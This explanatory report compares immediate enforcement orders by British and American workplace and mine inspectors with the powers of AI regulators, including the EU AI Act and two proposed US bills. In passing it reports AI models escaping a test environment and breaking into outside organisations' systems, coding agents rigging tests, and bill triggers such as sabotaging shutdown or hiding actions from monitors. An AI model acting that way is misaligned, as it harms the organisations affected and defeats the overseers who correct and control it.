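# Fast-escalation enforcement powers for AI safety regulators and their effect on safety

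## What it means to give a safety regulator fast enforcement powers

Most safety regulators enforce the law in steps. They warn a company, negotiate with it, fine it and, if none of that works, take it to court. Some can also go straight to an order. An inspector who finds a serious danger can tell the company to fix it or stop, and the company has to obey without waiting for a judge to review the order. Inspectors of mines, workplaces and ships have long had this power. Governments are now working out how much of it AI regulators should have, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI regulator has had powers that go as far as taking a model off the market.

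A house renovation in Eccles, Manchester, is a simple example. On 17 February 2022, an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, happened to drive past and saw a rendering company working from scaffolding with gaps that someone could fall through. Without involving a court, HSE banned any further use of the scaffold by serving the company with a prohibition notice, an inspector's order to stop an activity that risks serious injury. Six days later, the same inspector drove past again and saw two workers on the scaffold. The house had also changed colour, so the rendering had evidently continued. HSE later reported that the company pleaded guilty and that Manchester Magistrates' Court fined it £3,000 plus £1,000 in costs in November 2023, 21 months after the inspector first saw the gaps.

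An American inspector looking at the same scaffold could not have stopped the work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most US workplaces, has "no authority to order the closing of a worksite", according to its *Field Operations Manual*. The inspector first asks the employer to move the workers and fix the hazard. If the employer refuses, the inspector gets the area director's permission to post a notice at the site alleging an imminent danger, and tells the workers they have a right to refuse to work there. The agency's regional managers and lawyers then decide whether to go to court or have the inspector remove the notice. *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of OSHA's governing statute, leaves the order to a federal district court. A restraining order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

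The British and American systems differ in what happens when an employer refuses to comply, not in how quickly the agency acts. OSHA aims to inspect a reported imminent danger the same day, or the next day at the latest, and an employer who agrees to clear the scaffold may do so as quickly in Ohio as in Manchester. An employer who refuses is breaking the law in Britain from the moment the order takes effect, while in the United States the agency still has to persuade a judge to order compliance.

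### The terms

An immediate order is a regulator's binding instruction to stop or fix something now, and it takes effect before any court has ruled. The Eccles notice was an immediate order, but OSHA's posted notice is not, because it only warns workers. US mine inspectors, who work under a different law, can issue a withdrawal order, an immediate order that removes miners from an area until the operator corrects a danger or violation. British inspectors can also issue a milder order, the improvement notice, which requires a company to remedy a breach by a set date.

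Fast escalation means moving from a finding to a binding order within hours or days, without first trying every milder step. A regulator with the power to issue immediate orders may still rarely use it, or use it only after months of letters. Even where the law allows speed, inspectors have to exercise judgement. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*, a guide for its own inspectors, gives them a framework for deciding whether a notice is proportionate and requires them to record their reasons.

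Every order also needs release conditions, which a company must show it has met before the regulator lifts the order. For a scaffold they are easy to write down (close the gaps, have a competent person inspect it), but even in ordinary workplaces they range from a finished repair to something closer to a promise. OSHA has no order to lift, but it faces the same problem when it decides whether an employer has dealt with an imminent danger. It may accept a good-faith effort showing that a permanent fix will come as soon as possible, with protective equipment in the meantime if that removes the immediate danger. It also tells inspectors to verify the employer's claims on site. The equivalent check is much less clear for an AI model that has proved able to break into other people's computers.

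That check depends on evidence access, the regulator's legal and practical ability to see records, staff, systems and models for itself. The Eccles inspector had unusually easy access because he could see both the hazard and, six days later, the breach from his car.

### Orders, corrections and harm avoided

People debating these powers often conflate enforcement activity, compliance and safety outcomes. Enforcement activity is what the regulator does, such as how many orders it issues. Compliance is whether companies correct the violations. Safety outcomes are whether injuries, deaths and accidents occur.

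Enforcement activity is the easiest to count, because the regulator produces the records itself, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If the number of prohibition notices doubles in a year, sites may have become more dangerous, the regulator may have hired more inspectors, or the same inspectors may have started issuing notices more readily. Measuring compliance requires at least a second visit. Measuring a safety outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened without the order. Researchers can't observe that, so they have to estimate it from similar sites or from the same sites at other times.

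The Eccles case counts as one enforcement action and no compliance, and HSE reported no injury. A second British case may show the reverse, compliance followed by injury. In July 2023 a tower scaffold fell onto Putney High Street in London, trapping and seriously injuring two passers-by. According to HSE's *Company and director fined after public seriously injured by falling scaffold tower*, the contractor, Add Prop Limited, had assembled it incorrectly and covered it in sheeting, which caught the wind. The company had already received a prohibition notice for unsafe work on a tower scaffold at another site, and HSE does not report that it disobeyed that notice. If the company complied, the records would show an order issued and a violation corrected, despite the later injuries.

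The two cases show that a count of orders, or even of corrected violations, can't substitute for a count of injuries. They don't show how prohibition notices usually work, because both come from press releases about prosecutions, where a site whose company read the notice and fixed the scaffold would never appear.

The Putney case may also be an example of formal compliance, which means meeting the wording of an order without reducing the danger that prompted it. That depends on what the danger was. If it was one badly built tower, an order could remove it completely. But HSE found that the company let untrained people put up towers, and if that was the danger, an order about a single tower would have left most of it in place.

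### Who oversees frontier AI models

Governments worry most about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. A few companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Only one of the three public bodies that come up most in debates about controlling these models is a regulator, and the other two only test them.

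The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a graduated sequence. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require a provider to take measures, which in the extreme case means restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Providers also face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the office has publicly used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent requests in late August, some about the safety and security of models and others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European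 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models but has no power to issue orders. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' underlying capabilities. This access depends on agreements with the companies, and the improvements that follow are also voluntary. NIST has since renamed the center to match the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary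 agreements, evaluations and standards among its tasks, but no enforcement role. Other parts of the US government can act more forcefully. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* mentions in passing that the administration blocked Anthropic in June 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, is also a testing body. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Britain has no dedicated AI law, so the institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, while existing watchdogs such as the communications regulator Ofcom deal with AI in their own sectors. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, argued that this leaves a gap in enforcement and called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access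 to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Events that autumn gave the argument some support. In September, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again. Asked how long that would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A workplace inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will ask the builder to refuse access.

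HSE's inspector in Eccles could spot the hazard, judge it and get an order issued more or less on his own. For frontier models, those abilities are split between institutions. The British institute, which NDTV Profit describes as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, can't issue orders. The AI Office can, but Christoph considers it badly under-resourced for its mandate, with a small unit for the riskiest models and an even smaller pool of outside experts qualified to evaluate them.

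### The question, and why AI cannot yet answer it

Whether fast enforcement powers reduce harm and when they produce only formal compliance are separate questions. Immediate orders might cut injuries on average across thousands of workplaces and still achieve nothing where the hazard is hard to see and the paperwork is easy to produce. Frontier AI looks worryingly similar to those workplaces. Christoph warns that the EU's system could end up producing documents that satisfy the law without giving anyone useful safety information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that raises a related concern. The signatories want the Commission to use every step available to it, up to fines and removal from the market, but they also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity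 to check those claims, for instance on computing power and evaluation results.

There is very little evidence about what happens after regulators order AI companies to fix or stop something. The AI Office's powers are four months old, and governments worldwide have issued only a few immediate orders against AI systems.

Time alone won't fix this, because the most feared harms are rare. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list for the most advanced models includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and loss of control over the systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a disaster would strike on average once in 20 years without fast enforcement powers and once in 40 years with them. That would be an enormous success. But if disasters arrive independently and at a steady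 rate, the chance of getting through any five years without one is about 78% without the powers ($e^{-0.25}$) and about 88% with them ($e^{-0.125}$). Five years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the powers worked. Researchers who study building sites or mines can hope to detect a much smaller effect, because they have data on thousands of workplaces and many injuries.

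Lesser incidents are more common and might serve as a substitute measure of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that some of its models had got into the infrastructure of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts both cases. A regulator that pushed companies to search harder would likewise probably see the number of reported incidents rise at first, even if the models were becoming safer. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were and what they changed in response, so better figures may become available.

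Most of the usable evidence so far comes from inspectorates that have issued immediate orders for decades in mines, workplaces, ships, care homes, prisons and banks. It is probably most useful for predicting how managers react when an inspector can shut them down, what makes inspectors hesitate, and how companies learn to satisfy the wording of an order. The measured size of any effect is less reliable as a guide, because a construction firm with one bad scaffold and a developer whose model serves millions of people differ in almost everything that might determine it. Studies of inspectors who already knew what a safe scaffold looked like also can't show how well the same power works for a regulator that is still finding out what a safe model looks like.

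## How an immediate order works, from finding to release

The inspector who stopped work on the Eccles scaffold used a power from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Parliament set out how it works in four short sections, 21 to 24, and they involve more decisions than a power to say "stop" might seem to need. Anyone drafting a similar power, whether for scaffolds or for AI models, has to decide:

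- what an inspector must find, and whether that includes a breach of the law
- how sure the inspector must be, and who has to prove the point if the company objects
- who can issue the order, and whether that person may issue it or must
- what the order can require, and how much of the company's activity it can cover
- when it takes effect
- whether an appeal suspends it
- what ends it, and who decides that the company has done enough
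- what happens to a company that disobeys

The standard of evidence and the appeal rules interact. An inspector who needs only reasonable suspicion can issue an order quickly, but if a company can suspend the order by filing an appeal, it works quickly only against companies that don't appeal.

### British improvement and prohibition notices

An inspector can serve an improvement notice only on someone who is breaking safety law, or who has broken it and is likely to do so again. To serve a prohibition notice, the inspector must believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. HSE's *Types of notice*, its guidance to inspectors, confirms that nobody has to have broken the law. The danger doesn't have to be imminent either, since Parliament removed that word from the section on prohibition notices in 1987. After a major rail accident halted trains along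 a route, an inspector served a prohibition notice, and a court held that this was lawful even though the service was unlikely to resume.

Inspectors can act faster when they don't have to prove a breach. Many British safety duties require only what is "reasonably practicable", so proving a breach can mean arguing about what else the company could have done and at what cost. An inspector who finds a gap in a scaffold can skip that argument and ask whether someone might fall through it.

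The Act requires only the inspector's opinion, but HSE expects inspectors to be able to defend it. HSE's *Conditions for a valid notice* tells them to have reasonable grounds and to consider whether their information would survive an appeal. It also advises them to take photographs and perhaps statements before they serve the notice, because people may stop cooperating afterwards. If the company appeals, it carries the burden of proof, according to HSE's *Drafting notices*, so in principle an undecided tribunal should leave the notice in place.

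A single inspector can serve either notice, and the Act doesn't require a manager to countersign it. The enforcing authority appoints each inspector in writing and lists the powers they may use. Under the Act, an inspector "may" serve a notice, so one who finds a serious risk can decide that a conversation is enough.

A prohibition notice bans an activity until the company has fixed the problems the inspector lists in it. An improvement notice sets a deadline, so it must require something the company can finish by then. In HSE's example, an inspector can order a company to fit a guard to a dangerous machine by a certain date, but can't order it to keep the guard in good condition forever. The inspector can instead order the company to set up a maintenance system by that date. Inspectors can't demand more than the law requires, and if they suggest a method, they must leave the company free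 to reach the same standard another way.

An order about one scaffold is narrower than it has to be. HSE advises inspectors that they can use the same facts to serve both a prohibition notice, to stop people using the defective scaffold, and an improvement notice, to deal with the poor procedures behind it. They can also write a notice for mobile equipment or travelling contractors that applies at any site in Great Britain. Either approach might have addressed the lack of training that HSE found in the Putney case.

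Government bodies are exempt. HSE can serve a "Crown notice" on the Ministry of Defence, for instance, but the notice isn't legally binding and nobody can prosecute the ministry for ignoring it.

The two notices differ most in their timing. A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal against an improvement notice, and at least that long to comply. Under section 24 of the 1974 Act, an appeal automatically suspends the notice until the case is over. A prohibition notice can take effect at once, and it stays in force during an appeal unless the company persuades the tribunal to suspend it. Inspectors can defer a prohibition notice if stopping suddenly would be more dangerous than continuing for a while, as it might be partway through a chemical process, but they rarely do. HSE deferred fewer than 1.5% of the 3,238 prohibition notices it issued in 2008/09, according to *Health and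 safety enforcement notices explained* (McMahon, 2010).

Immediate orders are now a smaller part of HSE's work than they were then. In 2024–25, the regulator completed over 13,200 inspections and issued about 1,200 prohibition notices and 3,200 improvement notices, according to the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025).

This combination leaves a gap on short jobs. Suppose a builder is breaking the law in a way that doesn't risk serious injury, and will finish in two weeks. The inspector can't serve a prohibition notice, and the builder will have left before an improvement notice falls due. HSE advises inspectors to remind the builder that continuing will count as an aggravating factor if the case gets to court.

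The notice lists the conditions for release. Once the company has remedied the listed matters, it can restart without anyone's permission. HSE tells inspectors to word notices so that a company can see for itself when it has complied. This spares a compliant company from waiting for an inspector, but it also makes the company, which wants to get back to work, the first to judge whether the danger has gone.

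HSE therefore usually checks later. HSE's *Notice* requires a visit within 10 working days after an improvement notice expires. When a company has stopped work under an immediate prohibition notice but hasn't yet fixed the problem, the inspector should return if the company is likely to resume, with the timing based on what the inspector knows about the company. Inspectors can stop work alone, but they need a line manager's agreement to accept documents instead of a visit. They can do this only if a visit isn't practicable, they are confident that the company will fix the hazard before restarting, and the documents confirm adequate action.

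Disobeying either notice is a crime, and Schedule 3A of the 1974 Act sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Sentences can be far lower, as with the £3,000 fine in Eccles. Publicity probably hurts many companies more than the penalty does. McMahon, a solicitor, noted that companies may have to declare a notice when they bid for work or renew insurance. HSE's *Notice of appeal* explains that some companies appeal even after complying, because the notice is on the public record.

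### The Chevron case

Inspectors who act on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided what should happen when they are. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*, Black (2018), writing for a unanimous court, recounts that an HSE inspector named Conner visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea with three specialist colleagues in April 2013. People reached the installation mainly by helicopter. The inspectors concluded that the stairways and gratings leading to the helideck were so corroded that someone could fall through them, and one inspector tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. Conner served a prohibition notice, stating that the weakened metal compromised safe evacuation.

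Chevron appealed in May. In July it arranged to remove the metalwork from the installation and test it. The expert report followed in March 2014, eleven months after the inspection. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had hit with the axe, which might well have passed if it had not been hit.

The employment tribunal considered the case both with and without the test results. It would have upheld the notice in a modified form if it had gone only by what Conner knew or should have known. When it took the test results into account, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury. It believed it was entitled to use the results, so it cancelled the notice. The rest of the litigation was about whether it had been right to use them.

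British courts had been changing their approach to this point for years. According to McMahon, tribunals before 2009 upheld a notice if the inspector had held the opinion genuinely and on reasonable grounds. A 2009 ruling required them to assess the risk at the time of the notice, and let a company rely on a work plan that hadn't been available on the day. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in England, in Rotary Yorkshire, limited tribunals to the facts that the inspector knew or ought to have known. The court reasoned that an inspector may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist, and that a tribunal shouldn't cast doubt on a notice the inspector may have had a duty to issue. Scotland's appeal court disagreed in the Chevron case. It thought a company should be able to prove that the inspector had the facts wrong, however reasonable the mistake.

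The Supreme Court sided with the Scottish judges. In Black's reading, the inspector's opinion is what matters when the inspector serves the notice, but a company appeals against the notice, not the opinion. The tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when the notice was served, and it can use any relevant evidence, including evidence collected later. A company still can't win by making repairs afterwards. If Chevron had strengthened weak stairs the following week, that would not have shown they were safe when Conner saw them.

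Chevron's case was stronger because the Act doesn't let an inspector withdraw an immediate prohibition notice, even after seeing proof that it was a mistake. Only an appeal can remove it, whereas an inspector can withdraw an improvement notice or a deferred prohibition notice before it falls due. Conner's lawyers argued that an inspector who accepted the mistake wouldn't enforce the notice. Black thought this inadequate because the company would still face a theoretical risk of prosecution and a real loss of reputation, and might have to make unnecessary repairs before restarting.

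The ruling's effect on inspectors' incentives is less clear. Black argued that it gives them no reason to hold back, and that they might even feel freer to act because a tribunal can correct a mistake later. Several features of the law support her view. The notice protects people from the moment the inspector serves it. A company that defies the notice commits an offence even if a tribunal later cancels it. Cancellation isn't a criticism of the inspector. McMahon also describes a 1998 decision in which a court dismissed a claim for damages over an inspector's negligent advice.

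That argument works only if inspectors and their managers don't mind losing appeals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stairs in a certain condition turn out to be dangerous one time in three. Inspectors would obviously be right to issue notices stopping people from using them. A tribunal would uphold nearly all of those notices under the Rotary Yorkshire rule. Under the Chevron rule, if every company tested its stairs and appealed, two out of three would be overturned, although no inspector had done anything wrong. A regulator that judged quality by its record on appeal would conclude that its inspectors were doing badly and push them to wait for better evidence, which took eleven months in Chevron's case.

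Legal costs could have the same effect, because a tribunal can award them to the winner. But most companies probably won't go as far as Chevron, which dismantled part of an offshore installation for laboratory tests. The company has to prove its case, and a small rendering firm couldn't gather evidence on that scale. The regulator's extra risk of losing is therefore concentrated in cases against large companies with good engineers.

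Lawyers noticed the ambiguity immediately. Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, wrote that notices had been hard to overturn even where a company could show that there had been no risk, and saw the ruling as an opportunity for companies. Clancy (2018), in *HSE enforcement*, asked whether it would lead to more notices as well as more appeals. Black based her prediction about inspectors on reasoning, and her judgment cites no data on how they behave. The fall in prohibition notices since 2008/09 doesn't show whether she was right either, since HSE's budget, its priorities and the sites it visits have also changed.

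### American mines and workplaces

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a US federal agency, enforces the Mine Act of 1977. Its inspectors can immediately close part of a mine under several sections of the Act, each with its own conditions.

Under govinfo's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, the official text of Section 107(a), an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area. A few people can stay, including those needed to fix the problem, officials with duties there and, according to OpenJurist's *30 USC 814*, qualified representatives of the miners.

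The trigger is harder to meet than the British one. The 1977 Act kept the definition from an earlier coal mine law, which MSHA reproduces: a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R* summarises a case in which an order at the Cottonwood Mine in Utah failed this test in 1991. MSHA had ordered a withdrawal after tests showed that drivers of large diesel scoops had serious blind spots. The mine had already adopted lighting and traffic rules to reduce the risk. The independent commission that reviews MSHA's orders held that the danger had to be impending, and that a hazard which might cause a serious accident at some point wasn't enough. It held the order invalid because the government hadn't proved imminence. Under the British rules, the inspector wouldn't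 have needed to show imminence, and the mine would have carried the burden of proof.

Two other kinds of withdrawal order don't require imminent danger. Mine inspectors normally respond to a violation by issuing a citation with a deadline for correcting it. If an inspector returns and finds that the operator hasn't fully corrected the violation, and sees no reason to extend the deadline, section 104(b) requires an order withdrawing miners from the affected area, even if the original violation was fairly minor.

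Under section 104(d), an inspector first issues a citation for a violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard and that resulted from the operator's "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which the review commission takes to mean something worse than ordinary negligence. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure within 90 days, the inspector issues a withdrawal order. Each similar violation after that brings a further order until an inspection of the mine finds none. These orders close the area without giving the operator the usual chance to correct the violation first. eCFR's *Pattern criteria* lists all three kinds of order among the records that MSHA reviews at least once a year to identify mines with a pattern of violations, which exposes them to a further power.

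Mine operators also have less scope than British companies to delay or to judge their own compliance. The Mine Act bars the review commission and the courts from granting temporary relief from an imminent danger order, whereas a British tribunal can suspend a prohibition notice. A closed area stays closed until an inspector allows it to reopen. For imminent danger, the inspector has to find that both the danger and the conditions or practices that caused it are gone, so a mine that cleared an explosive build-up of gas but didn't fix the faulty ventilation couldn't reopen the area.

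OSHA inspectors can't close a workplace themselves, and their ordinary citations are also weaker than mine inspectors'. If an employer contests a citation in good faith, the deadline for correcting the violation doesn't start to run until a separate review commission issues a final order. A mine operator who contests a citation still has to fix the problem on time or face a 104(b) order.

| Power | Trigger | Who issues it | Effect of an appeal | What ends it |
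|---|---|---|---|---|
| British improvement notice | A breach that is continuing or likely to recur | Inspector | Suspends the notice | The company remedies the breach |
| British prohibition notice | Risk of serious personal injury, with or without a breach | Inspector | None, unless the tribunal suspends the notice | The company remedies the matters listed |
| Mine Act 107(a) order | Imminent danger | Inspector, who must act | None, and no temporary relief | An inspector finds the danger and its causes gone |
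| Mine Act 104(b) order | Failure to correct a cited violation on time | Inspector, who must act | None, unless the commission grants temporary relief | An inspector finds the violation corrected |
| Mine Act 104(d) order | A further unwarrantable failure within 90 days of a citation for one | Inspector, who must act | None, unless the commission grants temporary relief | An inspector finds the violation corrected |
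| OSHA citation | A violation | OSHA | Suspends the correction deadline | The employer corrects the violation |
| Court order sought by OSHA | Imminent danger | Federal judge | None, unless a court suspends the order | The order expires or a court lifts it |

An OSHA citation works much like a British improvement notice, since a company can put off either by appealing.

The two American agencies also punish disobedience differently. A mine operator who knowingly defies a withdrawal order can go to prison for up to a year on a first conviction. An employer who ignores OSHA's posted warning faces a penalty only for the underlying violation, unless a judge has ordered the work to stop.

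## The powers AI regulators have and those proposed

Article 93 of the AI Act is the nearest thing in EU AI law to a prohibition notice. The Commission can use it to have a model taken off the market, but its three short paragraphs leave open much of what the British and American safety statutes specify. The United States has no equivalent yet, but members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would create one. The more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers nearly everything from the trigger for an order to the number of days a company has to ask for a hearing.

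### The European Union's route to a withdrawal

The AI Office will normally start with Article 91. It lets the Commission, acting through the office, demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. Article 92 lets the office test a model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. As Christoph explains, a scientific panel of independent experts can raise an alert about such a risk, and the office can appoint panel members to do the testing.

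The European Commission's *Article 93* then lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one
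- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

Only the request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation first. Read literally, this means the Commission must evaluate a model before asking for a better safeguard, but not before asking for the model to be taken off the market. But EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a recall in court on less evidence than it needs for a safeguard. If a model were already doing serious damage, though, the wording would probably let the Commission act before a full evaluation.

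Before it requests anything from a provider, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider of a systemic-risk model uses the dialogue to offer commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without any finding that it broke the law. This could be the quickest way to get a real improvement, because the provider knows best what it can change at short notice, but it means the Commission closes its case on the basis of a promise.

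The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 sets no minimum period before a measure takes effect. Article 94 takes its hearing rules from the EU's market surveillance regulation, under which an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but can act first and hear the company afterwards in an urgent case. On paper, the Commission could therefore go from a finding to a withdrawal in about two weeks, or in days if the danger was urgent.

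The AI Office doesn't seem to plan to work at that speed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The office's August requests for information are still the only publicly known formal steps.

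Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. They suggest that a regulator can open a case quickly and still take a long time to finish it, though they are an imperfect guide because a regulator that is slow to fine can still be quick to stop something dangerous.

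The fines in Article 101 make Article 93 binding, even though it uses the word "request". A provider can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if it intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but that ceiling is in Article 99 and applies to misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify products. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion.

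If a company refused to withdraw a model, the Commission could not fine it immediately. The Commission would first have to send the company preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's courts could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 also sets no expiry date for a withdrawal and no conditions for lifting it, so the provider and the AI Office would have to work these out during a crisis.

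Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so there is also a gap in coverage until then.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It would apply to a model's development and internal use as well as its release. British and American inspectors can already stop work that no customer ever sees, and an AI regulator probably needs the same power, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

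To meet the trigger, a model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A model likely to help someone kill 40 people wouldn't qualify, whereas an HSE inspector can stop work that endangers one person.

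The second part, imminence, is easier to meet than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the disaster itself could be years away as long as the risk is present. Almost any model that met the first part would also meet this one. A court might not accept that reading. The Cottonwood Mine order failed on this point, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that "imminent" must impose a real limit here too.

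The Secretary could act in two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it, in which case the Secretary has to explain why in writing. The order binds the developer from the moment it receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
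2. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing the risk, it must apply them and include the results. The order lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If Commerce serves an order on 1 March and the developer takes all ten days, the decision is due by 10 April and the order lapses on 15 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary issues one on the last day, the model could stay suspended until 14 July before anyone had to justify the suspension again. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, so if the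 developer asked for a hearing on the first day, the order would end on 7 April at the latest unless a final order had replaced it.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, whereas in Britain the company has to prove its case. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal rules for suspending companies from government contracts use the phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a low standard, and an official chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing.

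Courts could not review or pause a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The release rules are much better than the EU's. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe the fix, if one exists. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. This would avoid the problem in the Chevron case, where only an appeal could remove a mistaken notice. But the developer couldn't decide for itself that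 it had done enough and restart, as a British company can after repairing its scaffold.

The bill also allows an order when nobody knows how to fix the problem, which seems right for frontier models. An inspector who bans a scaffold can nearly always tell the company how to make it safe, but a regulator may not know how to fix a model that hides its abilities from its developer.

To prevent evasion, the proposal would extend an order against one model to versions that the developer had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, unless the order said otherwise. Renaming a system wouldn't exempt it. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could face a fine of up to $1 million, ten years in prison or both. The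 maximum prison sentence for disobeying a British notice is two years.

### The homeland security bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to build and maintain a way to slow or stop their own systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

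Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that developers would have to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable a single capability or shut it down completely. They might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no such duty, which may be a mistake, because an order to suspend a model within the hour isn't much use if hospitals or power companies rely on the model and nobody has planned how to switch them over.

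The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. An incident would count if unintended AI behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Many of the triggers require no harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from monitoring systems, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The last trigger could be very broad, because a coding agent that rigs a test so that its program appears to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and current models do such things fairly often. The main protection against overreaction is that any order would have to be proportionate to the severity and urgency of the incident, so officials might start by restricting one capability.

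The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and applies only to systems offered to outside users. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion, but its Secretary would have had to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

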